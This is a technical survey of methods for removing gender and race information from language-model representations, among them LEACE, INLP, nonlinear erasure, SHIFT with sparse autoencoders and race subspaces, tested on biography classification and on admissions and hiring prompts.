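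Zero ablation can also mix profession and gender. Suppose the first number in an embedding, *p*, represents only profession and the second, *g*, only gender, and the gender classifier's direction is (0.6, 0.8). Zero ablation along that direction changes the first number from *p* to 0.64*p* − 0.48*g*, so a profession classifier that uses only the first number becomes dependent on gender.

To see whether this happens in practice, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that did not use the unwanted attribute and then applied INLP. A good method should have left these classifiers unchanged, but on a task of judging whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever the attribute correlated with the label. On two sets of tweets, it fell below 60%.

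Stopping early did not solve the problem. In an artificial dataset where the label and the attribute agreed in 80% of texts, changing the attribute shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points at the round where accuracy began to drop, and the classifier relied on the attribute more than it had before the edit.

LEACE doesn't train gender classifiers, so it avoids the errors that training them introduces. It computes the average representations of men's and women's biographies directly and makes a single edit, so it needs no stopping rule and doesn't accumulate damage over hundreds of rounds. But the difference between those averages also includes profession whenever men and women do different jobs.

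### Gender within a profession

LEACE can fail Kumar and colleagues' test for this reason. Imagine 100 nurses, of whom 90 are women, and 100 professors, of whom 90 are men. Each embedding has two numbers: a profession score, which is 1 for professors and 0 for nurses, and a gender score, which is 1 for men and 0 for women. A classifier that reads only the profession score is perfectly accurate and ignores gender. LEACE makes the gender score the same for everyone, but it also changes the profession score:

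| | Profession score before LEACE | Profession score after LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 0 | 0.4 |
| Male nurses | 0 | −0.4 |
| Female professors | 1 | 1.4 |
| Male professors | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average for all women | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Average for all men | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Women had a lower average profession score only because fewer of them were professors. To make the averages equal, LEACE raises every woman's score by 0.4 and lowers every man's by the same amount. A linear classifier can no longer detect gender across the whole dataset, but anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the profession score.

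*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the task and the attribute each have two values and are associated with each other. An edit that gives the two attribute groups the same average representation overall must either leave a difference between the groups among examples with the same task label or destroy the linear signal for the task. The proof also applies to SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE designed to preserve the task signal.

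Their experiments used images, but the proof covers embeddings of any kind. In one test, the task was to detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and the attribute to erase was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for it. After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. But an attacker who used only the embeddings did worse at finding the tubes than one who guessed from the diagnosis, so an auditor who made only that comparison might have concluded that the erasure had worked.

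This probably explains part of what happened when Belrose and colleagues refitted their profession classifier. The true-positive gap compares men and women in the same profession, where LEACE does not remove gender differences. INLP, which trained its gender classifiers within single professions, kept the gap at 0.095 even after refitting. But it also removed far more of the embedding and reduced accuracy more, so the comparison does not isolate the cause.

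The choice between the two kinds of erasure depends on the standard of fairness. Belrose and colleagues showed that equal averages are equivalent to statistical parity for linear scores, where every linear score has the same average for men and women. Someone who wants male and female surgeons to have the same chance of being recognised as surgeons needs equal averages among surgeons instead. For that purpose, He and colleagues developed a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each task label. In the X-ray test, it recovered most of the accuracy that ordinary LEACE had lost, and its leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's.

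### Classifiers that are not linear

Neither INLP nor LEACE protects against nonlinear classifiers, which combine a vector's numbers in more complicated ways. In the word-vector test, where INLP had reduced a linear classifier to chance accuracy, a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. A different nonlinear classifier, of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used, did no better than chance, so one classifier's failure to recover gender doesn't show that others will fail too.

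Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear attacker without damaging the embedding, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could encode gender in a form as hard to decode as an encrypted message.

Several newer methods try to remove gender information that nonlinear classifiers can detect. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) applied earlier erasure methods to the biography embeddings, then tested whether several nonlinear classifiers could still predict gender. Even after the best earlier method, gender was still predictable at 8 percentage points above chance for ordinary BERT and 14 points above chance for a BERT further trained on professions. Their own method, Obliviator, brought gender prediction down to chance by reducing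 a measure of dependence that also captures nonlinear relationships, but profession accuracy fell too.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured a similar trade-off. When they kept 200 dimensions of the embedding, an attacker identified gender 56.8% of the time and profession accuracy was 68.5%. When they kept 50, the attacker's accuracy fell to 54.0% and profession accuracy fell to 54.2%.

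Some of this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. If an embedding contained no trace of gender, any classifier using it would have to assign each profession to men and women at the same rate. But far more of the surgeons in the data are men than women, so the classifier would have to make mistakes.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) achieve the best trade-off so far in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*. They train one network to compress each embedding into a code and another to rebuild the embedding from the code and the person's gender. The code does not need to contain gender because the second network receives it separately, and training penalises any dependence between the code and gender. The method does not use the profession labels.

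| Model that produced the embeddings | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |

Chance accuracy is about 56%, so gender remained somewhat readable in the Llama embeddings. The method has a mathematical guarantee, but it assumes that gender is independent of everything else in the embedding. That assumption fails for the biographies because profession and gender are related. Simai and colleagues say that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee".

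Akbari and colleagues found that the accuracy lost by erasing gender depends on the model as well as the data. When Obliviator could use the profession labels, it removed gender from DeepSeek's embeddings with only a mild loss of accuracy, but the loss was larger for BERT. They attribute the difference to more capable models keeping gender and profession more separate. If they are right, results for BERT overstate how much accuracy would be lost with a current model.

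### From professions to job applicants

*Addressing Bias in LLMs* studies a task that is closer to a hiring decision than predicting someone's current profession is. It uses 24,000 synthetic applicant profiles that combine these biographies with details such as education, experience and languages. Each profile has a fair score, computed without reference to gender, and a second score that includes a gender bias. The researchers train a scoring system on the biased scores and check whether it reproduces the bias.

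The study compares two remedies, both applied during training. The first identifies the words that most affect the score, deletes those that seem to act as proxies for gender, and retrains the scorer. The second trains the scorer alongside another network that tries to predict gender from the scorer's internal activations, and rewards the scorer for making that prediction difficult. The study found that these remedies prevented the scorer from reproducing the bias.

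The second remedy needs careful checking, because a gender predictor that does badly is weak evidence that the scorer ignores gender. Kumar and colleagues tested a similar kind of adversarial training on four datasets, and in most of them the classifier relied on the unwanted attribute about as much as it did after ordinary training. A more direct check is to compare the system's scores for men and women who have the same fair score.

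### Why generating models are harder to edit

In the biography classifiers, the edit is applied to a finished embedding that goes straight into a linear classifier. No later step can reintroduce gender, and a linear guarantee is enough because the classifier is linear. In a model that generates its own answer, the later layers are nonlinear, so the guarantee does not cover them, and attention can reintroduce gender from any token the edit missed. Labeling is also harder because a prompt may mention several people of different genders, while a biography describes one person.

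Belrose and colleagues adapted LEACE to this setting with a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They compute an edit for the first layer, apply it, run the edited activations through to the second layer, compute a new edit there, and continue through the last layer. Each edit changes the input to every later layer, so edits computed separately on the original model may not fully erase the attribute.

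The procedure was tested on parts of speech, such as noun and verb, rather than gender. Erasing them from Meta's LLaMA 7B raised the information needed to predict each byte of text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits, while removing random directions had no effect. In Pythia 12B it rose from 0.62 to 3.20 bits, worse than the 2.66 bits from guessing based on each token's frequency alone. Language models depend much more on grammar than on gender, so erasing gender would probably do less harm, but the experiment shows how much damage editing every layer can do.

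LEACE's edit can also make an activation longer. This isn't a problem with a single embedding, but over many layers some activations grew until the model produced no valid output. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with a simpler projection that never lengthens an activation.

Simai and colleagues had a related problem when using their networks to make a model's text less toxic. The second network never rebuilds an activation perfectly, and the small errors accumulate if the rebuilt version replaces the original at every generated token. They therefore kept the original activation and added only the difference between two rebuilt versions, one toxic and one not. This is steering rather than erasure, because the original activation is still there.

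## Switching off the gender features in a classifier's circuit

INLP and LEACE can't separate gender from profession if every professor in the data is a man and every nurse is a woman. The two sets of labels are then identical, so erasing gender also removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict profession.

Marks and colleagues developed SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming) for this situation. The labels don't show whether a feature is useful because it detects women or because it detects nurses. SHIFT relies on a person to make that judgement, which they can usually do by reading the passages where the feature is active.

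### Training on male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues used biographies of professors and nurses from the Bias in Bios dataset. They trained the classifier on an ambiguous set, which contained only male professors and female nurses, and tested it on a balanced set, which contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

They ran Pythia-70M on each biography and averaged the residual stream activations after the next-to-last layer over all the tokens. They then fitted a linear classifier to these averages and left the language model unchanged.

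The classifier named the right profession for 61.9% of the balanced set. Its gender accuracy, which is how often its answer matches the person's gender if "professor" counts as "male" and "nurse" as "female", was 87.4%. The classifier had therefore learned to sort people by gender more than by profession.

The target for gender accuracy is 50%. Male professors and female nurses make up half of the balanced set, and a perfect profession classifier's predictions match gender only for that half. Random guessing also gives 50%, so the figure is a good sign only when profession accuracy is high. A figure well below 50% would mean that the classifier did better on male nurses and female professors than on male professors and female nurses, the groups it was trained on.

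Together, the two accuracies show how the classifier did on each half of the test set. If *a* is its accuracy on male professors and female nurses and *b* its accuracy on female professors and male nurses, then:

- profession accuracy = (*a* + *b*) / 2
- gender accuracy = (*a* + 1 − *b*) / 2

Solving for the original classifier gives *a* = 99.3% and *b* = 24.5%. It correctly classified almost everyone who fit the training pattern and misclassified about three-quarters of the others.

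### Estimating the effect of half a million features

SHIFT begins by finding the features that most affect the classifier's answers. The classifier uses the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first activation, and five further layers. Marks and colleagues had one SAE for the embeddings and three for each further layer, covering the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream. Each of the 16 SAEs had 32,768 features, giving about 524,000 to consider.

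The effect of a feature on one biography is the change in a metric *m* when the feature's strength goes from its actual value *a* to zero:

effect = *m*(strength 0) − *m*(strength *a*)

Here *m* is the classifier's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the correct label. A positive effect means the classifier does worse without the feature. On the ambiguous set, gender features have positive effects because gender predicts the label.

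Measuring this exactly would take a separate run of the model for every feature. A cheaper approximation, attribution patching, uses the gradient, which is the slope of *m* as the feature's strength changes:

effect ≈ (slope of *m* at *a*) × (0 − *a*)

One forward pass and one backward pass through the model give the slopes for all the features at once. But the estimate is accurate only if the slope stays about the same between *a* and zero.

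Suppose a feature has a strength of 4. The loss falls steadily by 1 as the feature's strength rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. Ablating the feature raises the loss by 1, but attribution patching estimates the effect from the slope at 4, which is zero, so its estimate is zero.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the slope over several points between zero and the actual strength. Marks and colleagues used ten points, which in the example are 0, 0.4, 0.8 and so on up to 3.6. The slope is −1 at the first three points and zero at the other seven, so the average is −0.3. The estimate is then −0.3 × (0 − 4) = 1.2, much closer to the true effect of 1.

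The researchers chose integrated gradients because attribution patching underestimated effects in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. Early layers mostly process individual words, and pronouns such as "she" are among the clearest signs of gender, so mistakes there could hide the features that SHIFT is supposed to find. Integrated gradients need more computation because features in later layers depend on those in earlier ones, so the calculation can't cover them all at once. The extra computation was practical for a model as small as Pythia-70M.

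For each feature, the researchers added up its effects over all the tokens in a biography, then averaged the totals across biographies. They kept the 67 features whose average effect exceeded a threshold. A similar calculation estimates how strongly one feature affects another, and these links complete the feature circuit. SHIFT ablates only the features, not the links between them.

### Reading the features and removing them

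To interpret each of the 67 features, the researchers read the passages in a large collection of text where it was strongest and checked which words became more or less likely when they switched it off. One feature responded to words about women in women's biographies and made words such as "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. Another responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse), and they kept it. Many of the others detected gendered pronouns or names.

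The researchers judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to the task and set their strengths to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the linear classifier on the ambiguous set, using activations from the edited model. Gender still predicted every label in this data, but the activations now contained much less information about gender, so the classifier had to rely on profession.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
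|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Oracle, trained on the balanced set | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's profession accuracy and came within three percentage points of the oracle on the worst group, without using any balanced labels. Ablating 55 randomly chosen features had almost no effect, so the improvement depended on which features the researchers removed.

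The concept bottleneck method also doesn't require balanced labels. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords related to the two professions, such as "hospital", "surgery", "tenure" and "dissertation". They measured how similar each biography's activation was to the activation for each keyword, then trained a classifier on only those 20 similarities. This removed much of the dependence on gender, but less than SHIFT did.

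In the neuron row, the edit removes neurons, the individual numbers in the model's activations, instead of SAE features. Marks and colleagues found almost none of the neurons interpretable. In a separate rating exercise, machine learning researchers gave the most influential neurons in the biography task an average interpretability score of 36.0 out of 100, compared with 81.5 for the most influential features. Because a person could not decide which neurons to remove, Marks and colleagues used the balanced labels to choose those that contributed most to gender accuracy. Even with this advantage, the edit worked poorly, because the same neurons were also useful for recognising professions.

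Choosing features with balanced labels provides a benchmark for the researchers' judgement. Their choices gave the same profession accuracy as the 55 features that the labels identified as most responsible for gender accuracy. They appear to have done better on the worst group, but the 62.9% reported for the label-chosen features is inconsistent with the other figures in its row. Those features' profession and gender accuracies imply an average accuracy of 84.2% for female professors and male nurses, so if one group scored 62.9%, the other would have scored more than 100%. The figures may come from slightly different test samples, and small differences in worst-group accuracy should carry little weight.

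### Deleting the words works as well

The biographies may be too easy a test for SHIFT. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports the results of ablating only some of the 55 features. Ten of them are in the embedding layer, where each activation depends on a single token. Ablating just those ten gave 85.6% profession accuracy and 72.3% on the worst group, while ablating the other 45 gave 84% and 58.5%.

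The researchers then tried a method that needs no SAE. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" from the ambiguous set and trained a linear classifier on activations from an early layer of the same model. Its profession accuracy was 93.7%, and its worst-group accuracy was 89.2%, about the same as SHIFT with retraining.

Deleting words worked less well with activations from the later layer that Marks and colleagues used, where profession accuracy was 86.5%. SHIFT with retraining was better at that layer, but someone building a classifier can choose a different layer.

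De-Arteaga and colleagues still found large gaps between men and women after deleting names and pronouns, perhaps because their task was harder than telling nurses from professors. Their classifiers had to distinguish 28 occupations, some as close as surgeon and physician. Words such as "patients" and "research" are probably enough to separate nurses from professors in most cases.

The post concludes only that this dataset can't show whether SAEs are necessary, not that SHIFT is a bad method. A better test would use a spurious feature that the model has to infer from the text as a whole. Gender in résumés is a possible example, because the wording can hint at it even without names or pronouns.

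### Turning SHIFT into a score

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used SHIFT to compare SAEs. An SAE that separates gender from profession cleanly should allow a larger improvement than one that mixes them. Their score is the share of the gap between the biased classifier and the oracle that ablation closes:

score = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (oracle accuracy − biased accuracy)

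A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the edited classifier is as accurate as the oracle. For the original SHIFT experiment without retraining, the score is (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The same calculation with worst-group accuracy gives 0.76, so the average somewhat overstates how well the edit worked for the group with the most errors.

Instead of having a person judge the features, Karvonen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet read examples for each feature and rate how closely it related to gender or to each profession. They improved the instructions by comparing Claude's ratings with their own for 60 examples. Agreement reached 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude tended to miss features that were related to a concept.

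A faster version omits the AI judge and ablates the features that contribute most to a classifier trained to predict the spurious feature. The scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81. SAEBench, a set of benchmarks for SAEs, later included the score as "spurious correlation removal".

The type of SAE made a clear difference. SHIFT originally required 16 SAEs, but Karvonen and colleagues reached 90% profession accuracy on Pythia-70M with one SAE of a newer type. This type allows only a fixed number of features to be active on each token.

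A high score on another model doesn't necessarily mean that the edit removed gender bias. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on the ambiguous set with activations from Gemma-2-2B, a larger model from Google, it mostly learned profession. Its accuracy was 86% for profession and 64% for gender, which left little gender bias to correct. So they reversed the task and ablated profession features, which raised gender accuracy to 83%. This tests whether an SAE can separate the two concepts, which is the purpose of the score, but it is less informative about fairness.

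The amount of bias also depended on the training settings. With a large batch size (many examples per training step), the Gemma classifier barely learned gender, even though gender predicted every label. Before editing a model's features, it is therefore worth checking whether different training settings would reduce the bias.

### Larger models need the retraining step

Marks and colleagues also tested SHIFT on Gemma-2-2B, with a classifier that did depend on gender. They judged 43 of the 46 features in its circuit irrelevant. Ablating them reduced gender accuracy from 81.9% to 51.5%, close to the target, but profession accuracy rose only from 67.7% to 76.0%. The oracle's accuracy was 95.0%, so the score is 0.30.

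The equations for *a* and *b* show why the score is so low. Accuracy on female professors and male nurses rose from 35.8% to 74.5%, but accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from 99.6% to 77.5%. The edit nearly ended the classifier's dependence on gender but also made it worse at recognising professions. Retraining raised profession accuracy to 95.0% and left gender accuracy at 52.4%, so most of the information about profession was still in the activations. A low score can therefore mean that the classifier needs retraining rather than that gender still influences it.

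Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison and added Gemma-2-9B, which has about nine billion parameters. They also introduced CircuitLasso, a faster way to find the features. It fits a linear classifier to the SAE features at one layer and penalises the total size of the weights, so that most become very small. A person then examines the features with the largest weights and sets those related to gender to zero.

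| Method | Gemma-2-2B, profession | Gemma-2-2B, worst group | Gemma-2-9B, profession | Gemma-2-9B, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 69.6% | 4.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
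| Oracle | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

On both models, SHIFT without retraining did much worse than the concept bottleneck, which needs only a list of keywords. With retraining, both feature methods performed about as well as the oracle. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the concept bottleneck was only one to two points behind the two feature methods in profession accuracy and equal to or better than both on the worst group. SHIFT's clear advantage over this simpler method on Pythia-70M had almost disappeared on the largest model.

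CircuitLasso's main benefit is speed. On Gemma-2-9B it took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT, because it needs no gradients from the language model. On Pythia-70M it took 37 seconds instead of 258 and reached 90.5% profession accuracy without retraining, two points more than SHIFT. These times exclude interpreting the features. On the largest model, a person had to read 59 features for CircuitLasso and 71 for SHIFT, which would probably take longer than either calculation.

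CircuitLasso chooses features by how well they predict the label, whereas SHIFT estimates the effect of removing them. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* compared two similar approaches in Gemma-2-9B, this time in the language model itself. Removing features chosen by their estimated effect reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, but features chosen by correlation worked better for bias about education. The best way to choose features may therefore depend on the bias.

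### Training an autoencoder on biographies

SHIFT can remove only what its SAEs represent as features. An SAE trained on general text may have no feature for a concept that is rare in that text, even if the concept is common in biographies. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to fix this with specialised SAEs. They used five example biographies to search a large collection of text for similar passages, then continued training the Pythia-70M SAEs on the roughly 8 million tokens they found.

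| SAEs used for SHIFT | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Specialised | 90.2% | 53.4% | 88.5% |
| General, with one-eighth of the features | 80.5% | 68.2% | 48.6% |
| Specialised, with one-eighth of the features | 89.6% | 52.2% | 78.8% |

Specialisation probably adds less than the reported 12.5 points on the worst group. Muhamed and colleagues used balanced labels, rather than human judgement, to find the features most responsible for gender accuracy, and tried removing different numbers of them, up to 200. Their figures for the general SAEs are identical to those that Marks and colleagues obtained by human judgement, so part of the gain may come from the different way of choosing features. The 88.5% is also slightly too high to be consistent with the other two figures in its row, which imply an average of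 86.8% for female professors and male nurses.

Retraining the classifier nearly eliminated the gain from specialisation. Worst-group accuracy after retraining was 89.5% with the specialised SAEs and 89.0% with the general ones.

The smaller SAEs give stronger evidence that SAE quality matters. To imitate an SAE that lacks relevant features, Muhamed and colleagues kept only 4,096 of each SAE's 32,768 features. Gender accuracy then stayed at 68.2% after ablation, and retraining the classifier did not reduce it. If the SAE has no feature for part of the gender signal, that part stays in the activations, and retraining on the ambiguous set encourages the classifier to use it. Specialised training fixed most of this problem. With the small specialised SAEs, the retrained classifier reached 93.2% profession accuracy and 88.5% on the worst group.

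### Features that mix gender with something else

A feature can also represent gender together with information that a classifier needs. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) found this problem when they tried to remove gender from CLIP's embeddings of celebrity photographs. CLIP is a model that represents images and text in the same space. They measured bias by retrieving 500 photographs for a text query and comparing the proportions of men and women with those in the whole collection. A bias score of zero means that the proportions are the same.

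They also checked whether the edited embeddings could still be used to identify hair colour. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Edit | Bias score | Hair colour, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Subtract the selected SAE features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Select-and-Project | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Subtracting the features, the usual kind of ablation, reduced bias the most but made hair colour almost impossible to identify in the worst-performing group. Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the SAE had features for "male person" and "female person" rather than for "male" or "female" alone, so removing both also removed what they had in common, including information about hair.

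Their own method, Select-and-Project, tries to remove only the difference:

1. Use photographs labelled by gender to find the 16 features whose strengths differ most between men and women.
2. Train a small classifier to predict gender from those 16 features.
3. Combine the features into one direction, using the classifier's weights. Features for men and women get opposite signs, so what they share cancels out.
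4. Remove each embedding's component along that direction, as in zero ablation.

The resulting demographic direction, made from SAE features, reduced the bias score by about 30% with almost no loss of information about hair colour. A direction learned from the embeddings without the SAE raised the score to 0.146, so the features did help here. Bărbălau and colleagues report an improvement by a factor of up to 3.2 over conventional use of SAEs, but the conventional version in that comparison scored 0.260, more than twice the score of the unmodified embeddings.

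The best results came from combining Select-and-Project with BendVLM, a method that edits the embedding of the text query. The combination lowered the bias score to 0.010, compared with 0.019 for BendVLM alone. Select-and-Project needs gender labels, so it can't replace SHIFT when gender and the task label always coincide. Its final version also handles only attributes with two values, so it doesn't work with most ways of recording race.

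For *Evaluating Feature Steering* (2024), Anthropic had already strengthened and weakened 29 features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that generates its own answers. Moderate changes could alter the model's bias with little loss of general ability, but stronger changes made it less capable. Some features also affected biases that their labels did not mention. For example, strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias as well. The study steered features rather than ablating them, but it shows that reading the passages where a feature is active may not reveal everything the feature does.

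### Where SHIFT is worth the effort

SHIFT has little to offer when balanced labels exist. The oracle in these experiments is an ordinary linear classifier trained on balanced data. On Pythia-70M, it did better on the worst group than SHIFT with retraining, and it needs neither an SAE nor a person to read features. Even a modest number of biographies of male nurses and female professors might therefore be more useful than a feature circuit, although these experiments did not test how many would be needed.

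Without such labels, simpler methods still work if someone can describe the problem in words. If the spurious feature appears in a known set of words, deleting them may be enough. If keywords can describe the task, a concept bottleneck takes little compute and works well on larger models.

SHIFT should be most useful when nobody knows beforehand what the classifier has learned, because it starts with the features that affect the answer and doesn't require anyone to name an attribute first. Marks and colleagues present this as one of its strengths. But they built the gender bias into the training set themselves, so they knew what to look for. The experiment doesn't show how often a person would recognise an unexpected spurious feature among dozens of others.

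People may also disagree about which features are irrelevant. A feature that responds to "husband" is irrelevant to classifying professions, but one that responds to descriptions of caring for others could reflect either nursing or a stereotype about women. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that interpretations may vary between people and between tasks. They did not measure how much the results would change if someone else chose which features to switch off.

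A retrained classifier could also learn gender from the SAEs' error terms, though its gender accuracy of 52.0% suggests that this hardly happened with the biographies. Researchers can't simply discard the error terms, because removing them from the residual stream severely disrupted the model in the grammar tasks that Marks and colleagues used to test their circuits.

CircuitLasso avoids the problem by giving the classifier only the SAE features, without converting them back into activations, which is possible because the classifier is the last step. When a language model makes the decision itself, its later layers need complete activations, so the error term has to stay. Researchers have since applied SHIFT's procedure to patient notes, where the language model makes the decision itself.

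## Race subspaces in admissions and hiring, and whether one edit serves several tasks

SHIFT worked best after researchers retrained the classifier, which isn't an option when the language model makes the decision itself. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, tried to remove race in this setting by editing a race subspace, a set of several hundred directions that together encode the race a model infers from an applicant's name.

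### Invented applicants with names from four groups

In the admissions task, the prompt names one of 20 American universities and gives the applicant's name, grade average, number of campus clubs and number of strong recommendation letters. In the hiring task, it names one of 40 jobs and gives the applicant's name, years of experience, highest degree and number of referrals from current employees. Nguyen and Tan drew every value at random, so qualifications are unrelated to race. The model answers Yes or No.

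Only the first name signals race. The researchers used 100 first names for each of four groups, including Connor (White), Lakesha (Black), Diego (Latino) and Haruto (Asian). The White, Black and Latino names came from earlier research on hiring, and the Asian names came from a language model.

They tested two small open models, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. With some prompt wordings, a model accepted everyone, rejected everyone or showed no bias, so the researchers adjusted the wording until decisions differed by race. Gemma's admissions prompt described a university that accepts 1% of applicants, yet Gemma accepted about 55%.

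The experiments therefore test whether an edit can remove a bias and don't measure how common the bias is. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested three larger models, with seven to eight billion parameters, on the admissions task. Names that signalled different races or genders changed those models' average acceptance rates by at most about half a percentage point.

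The gaps were much larger in Gemma and LLaMA. Gemma favoured White and Asian names over Black and Latino names in both tasks, and its university acceptance rate was about 15 points higher for White applicants than for Black applicants. LLaMA's hiring rate was over 25 points higher for applicants with Asian names than for those with White names. Unlike Gemma, most of the newer models that Wang and colleagues studied favoured Black applicants over White applicants.

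### How BiasScore works

Nguyen and Tan ask for four decisions on each set of qualifications, one under a name from each group. They write each yes as 1 and each no as 0, then calculate:

BiasScore = 100 × (standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all profiles)

If a model accepts two groups and rejects two, the mean is 0.5 and every decision is 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is 0.5 and the profile scores 50, the maximum. If a model accepts one group and rejects three, the mean is 0.25. The squared distance from the mean is 0.5625 for the accepted group and 0.0625 for each rejected group. These average 0.1875, whose square root is 0.433, so the profile scores 43.3. If all four decisions are the same, the profile scores 0.

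A profile can score only 0, 43.3 or 50, so the average shows roughly what share of profiles had an answer that changed across the four names. Gemma's admissions score of 13.54 means that the answer changed for 27–31% of profiles. LLaMA's hiring score of 26.79 means that it changed for 54–62%.

BiasScore does not show which group benefits. It also counts borderline decisions that flip because of one particular name, whatever race the name signals. A model that rejects everyone scores a perfect 0, so Nguyen and Tan also report how much each remedy changes the average acceptance rate.

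### Instructions that moved everyone

The researchers first added anti-bias sentences to the prompt. The table gives the BiasScore for each, with the percentage-point change in the acceptance rate in brackets.

| Added sentence | Gemma, admissions | Gemma, hiring | LLaMA, admissions | LLaMA, hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.54 | 8.55 | 14.20 | 26.79 |
| Do not discriminate | 19.60 (−25) | 20.34 (−20) | 0.87 (+47) | 1.79 (+30) |
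| Discrimination is illegal and unethical | 23.07 (−13) | 20.63 (−36) | 0.05 (+48) | 1.30 (+30) |
| Ignore affirmative action | 0.00 (−55) | 0.00 (−64) | 16.52 (+28) | 0.65 (+30) |
| It is very important that demographics have no influence | 5.49 (−52) | 0.00 (−64) | 0.00 (+48) | 0.60 (+30) |

When Gemma was told not to discriminate, its bias score in hiring more than doubled. The scores near zero are no better, because they occurred when a model accepted or rejected almost everyone. LLaMA accepted 52% of university applicants without such instructions and nearly all of them with most of the instructions.

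These results are strong evidence against adding such a sentence to these prompts, but weaker evidence that the models can't follow instructions about fairness. Each sentence changed how selective the model was, and Nguyen and Tan did not reword the rest of the prompt to restore the original acceptance rate. A sentence about illegality had also been among the most effective instructions for Claude 2.0, a much larger model.

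### Training a subspace to imitate a name swap

To find the race subspace, Nguyen and Tan used distributed alignment search. It needs no racial labels, only pairs of applicants and the model's own answers:

1. Choose two applicants, a target and a source. In one pair from the training data, the target is Scott, who has a 3.46 grade average, eight clubs and two letters. The source is Deandre, who has much weaker qualifications.
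2. Put the source's name on the target's application and record the model's answer. Gemma accepts Scott but rejects the same qualifications under the name Deandre, so the answer to imitate is no.
3. Run the model on Scott's original application. At a chosen layer and token, replace the part of the activation that lies in a candidate subspace with the same part of Deandre's activation.
4. Compare the resulting answer with the answer from step 2, and adjust the subspace to make a match more likely.
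5. Repeat this over about 2,000 pairs, then test the subspace on new ones.

The activation after the swap in step 3 is:

new activation = (target's activation outside the subspace) + (source's activation inside the subspace)

Suppose activations had three numbers and the subspace covered only the first. If the target's activation is (5, 2, 7) and the source's is (1, 3, 4), the swap gives (1, 2, 7). In a real subspace, each direction usually mixes many of the activation's numbers.

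The test is demanding because the source has different qualifications. If the subspace also carried grades, the swap would bring Deandre's weak grades into Scott's application and often produce the wrong answer. The researchers measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of new pairs for which swapping the subspace values inside the model gives the same answer as swapping the names in the text. They balanced the pairs so that always giving the target's original answer would not score well.

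Gemma's best accuracy was 85% in admissions, at layer 10 of 18, and 84% in hiring, at layer 12. Both came from the last token of the prompt, immediately before the answer. At the last token of the name, accuracy reached only 66%, perhaps because names of different lengths put the relevant tokens in different positions. LLaMA's best accuracy was 72–74%.

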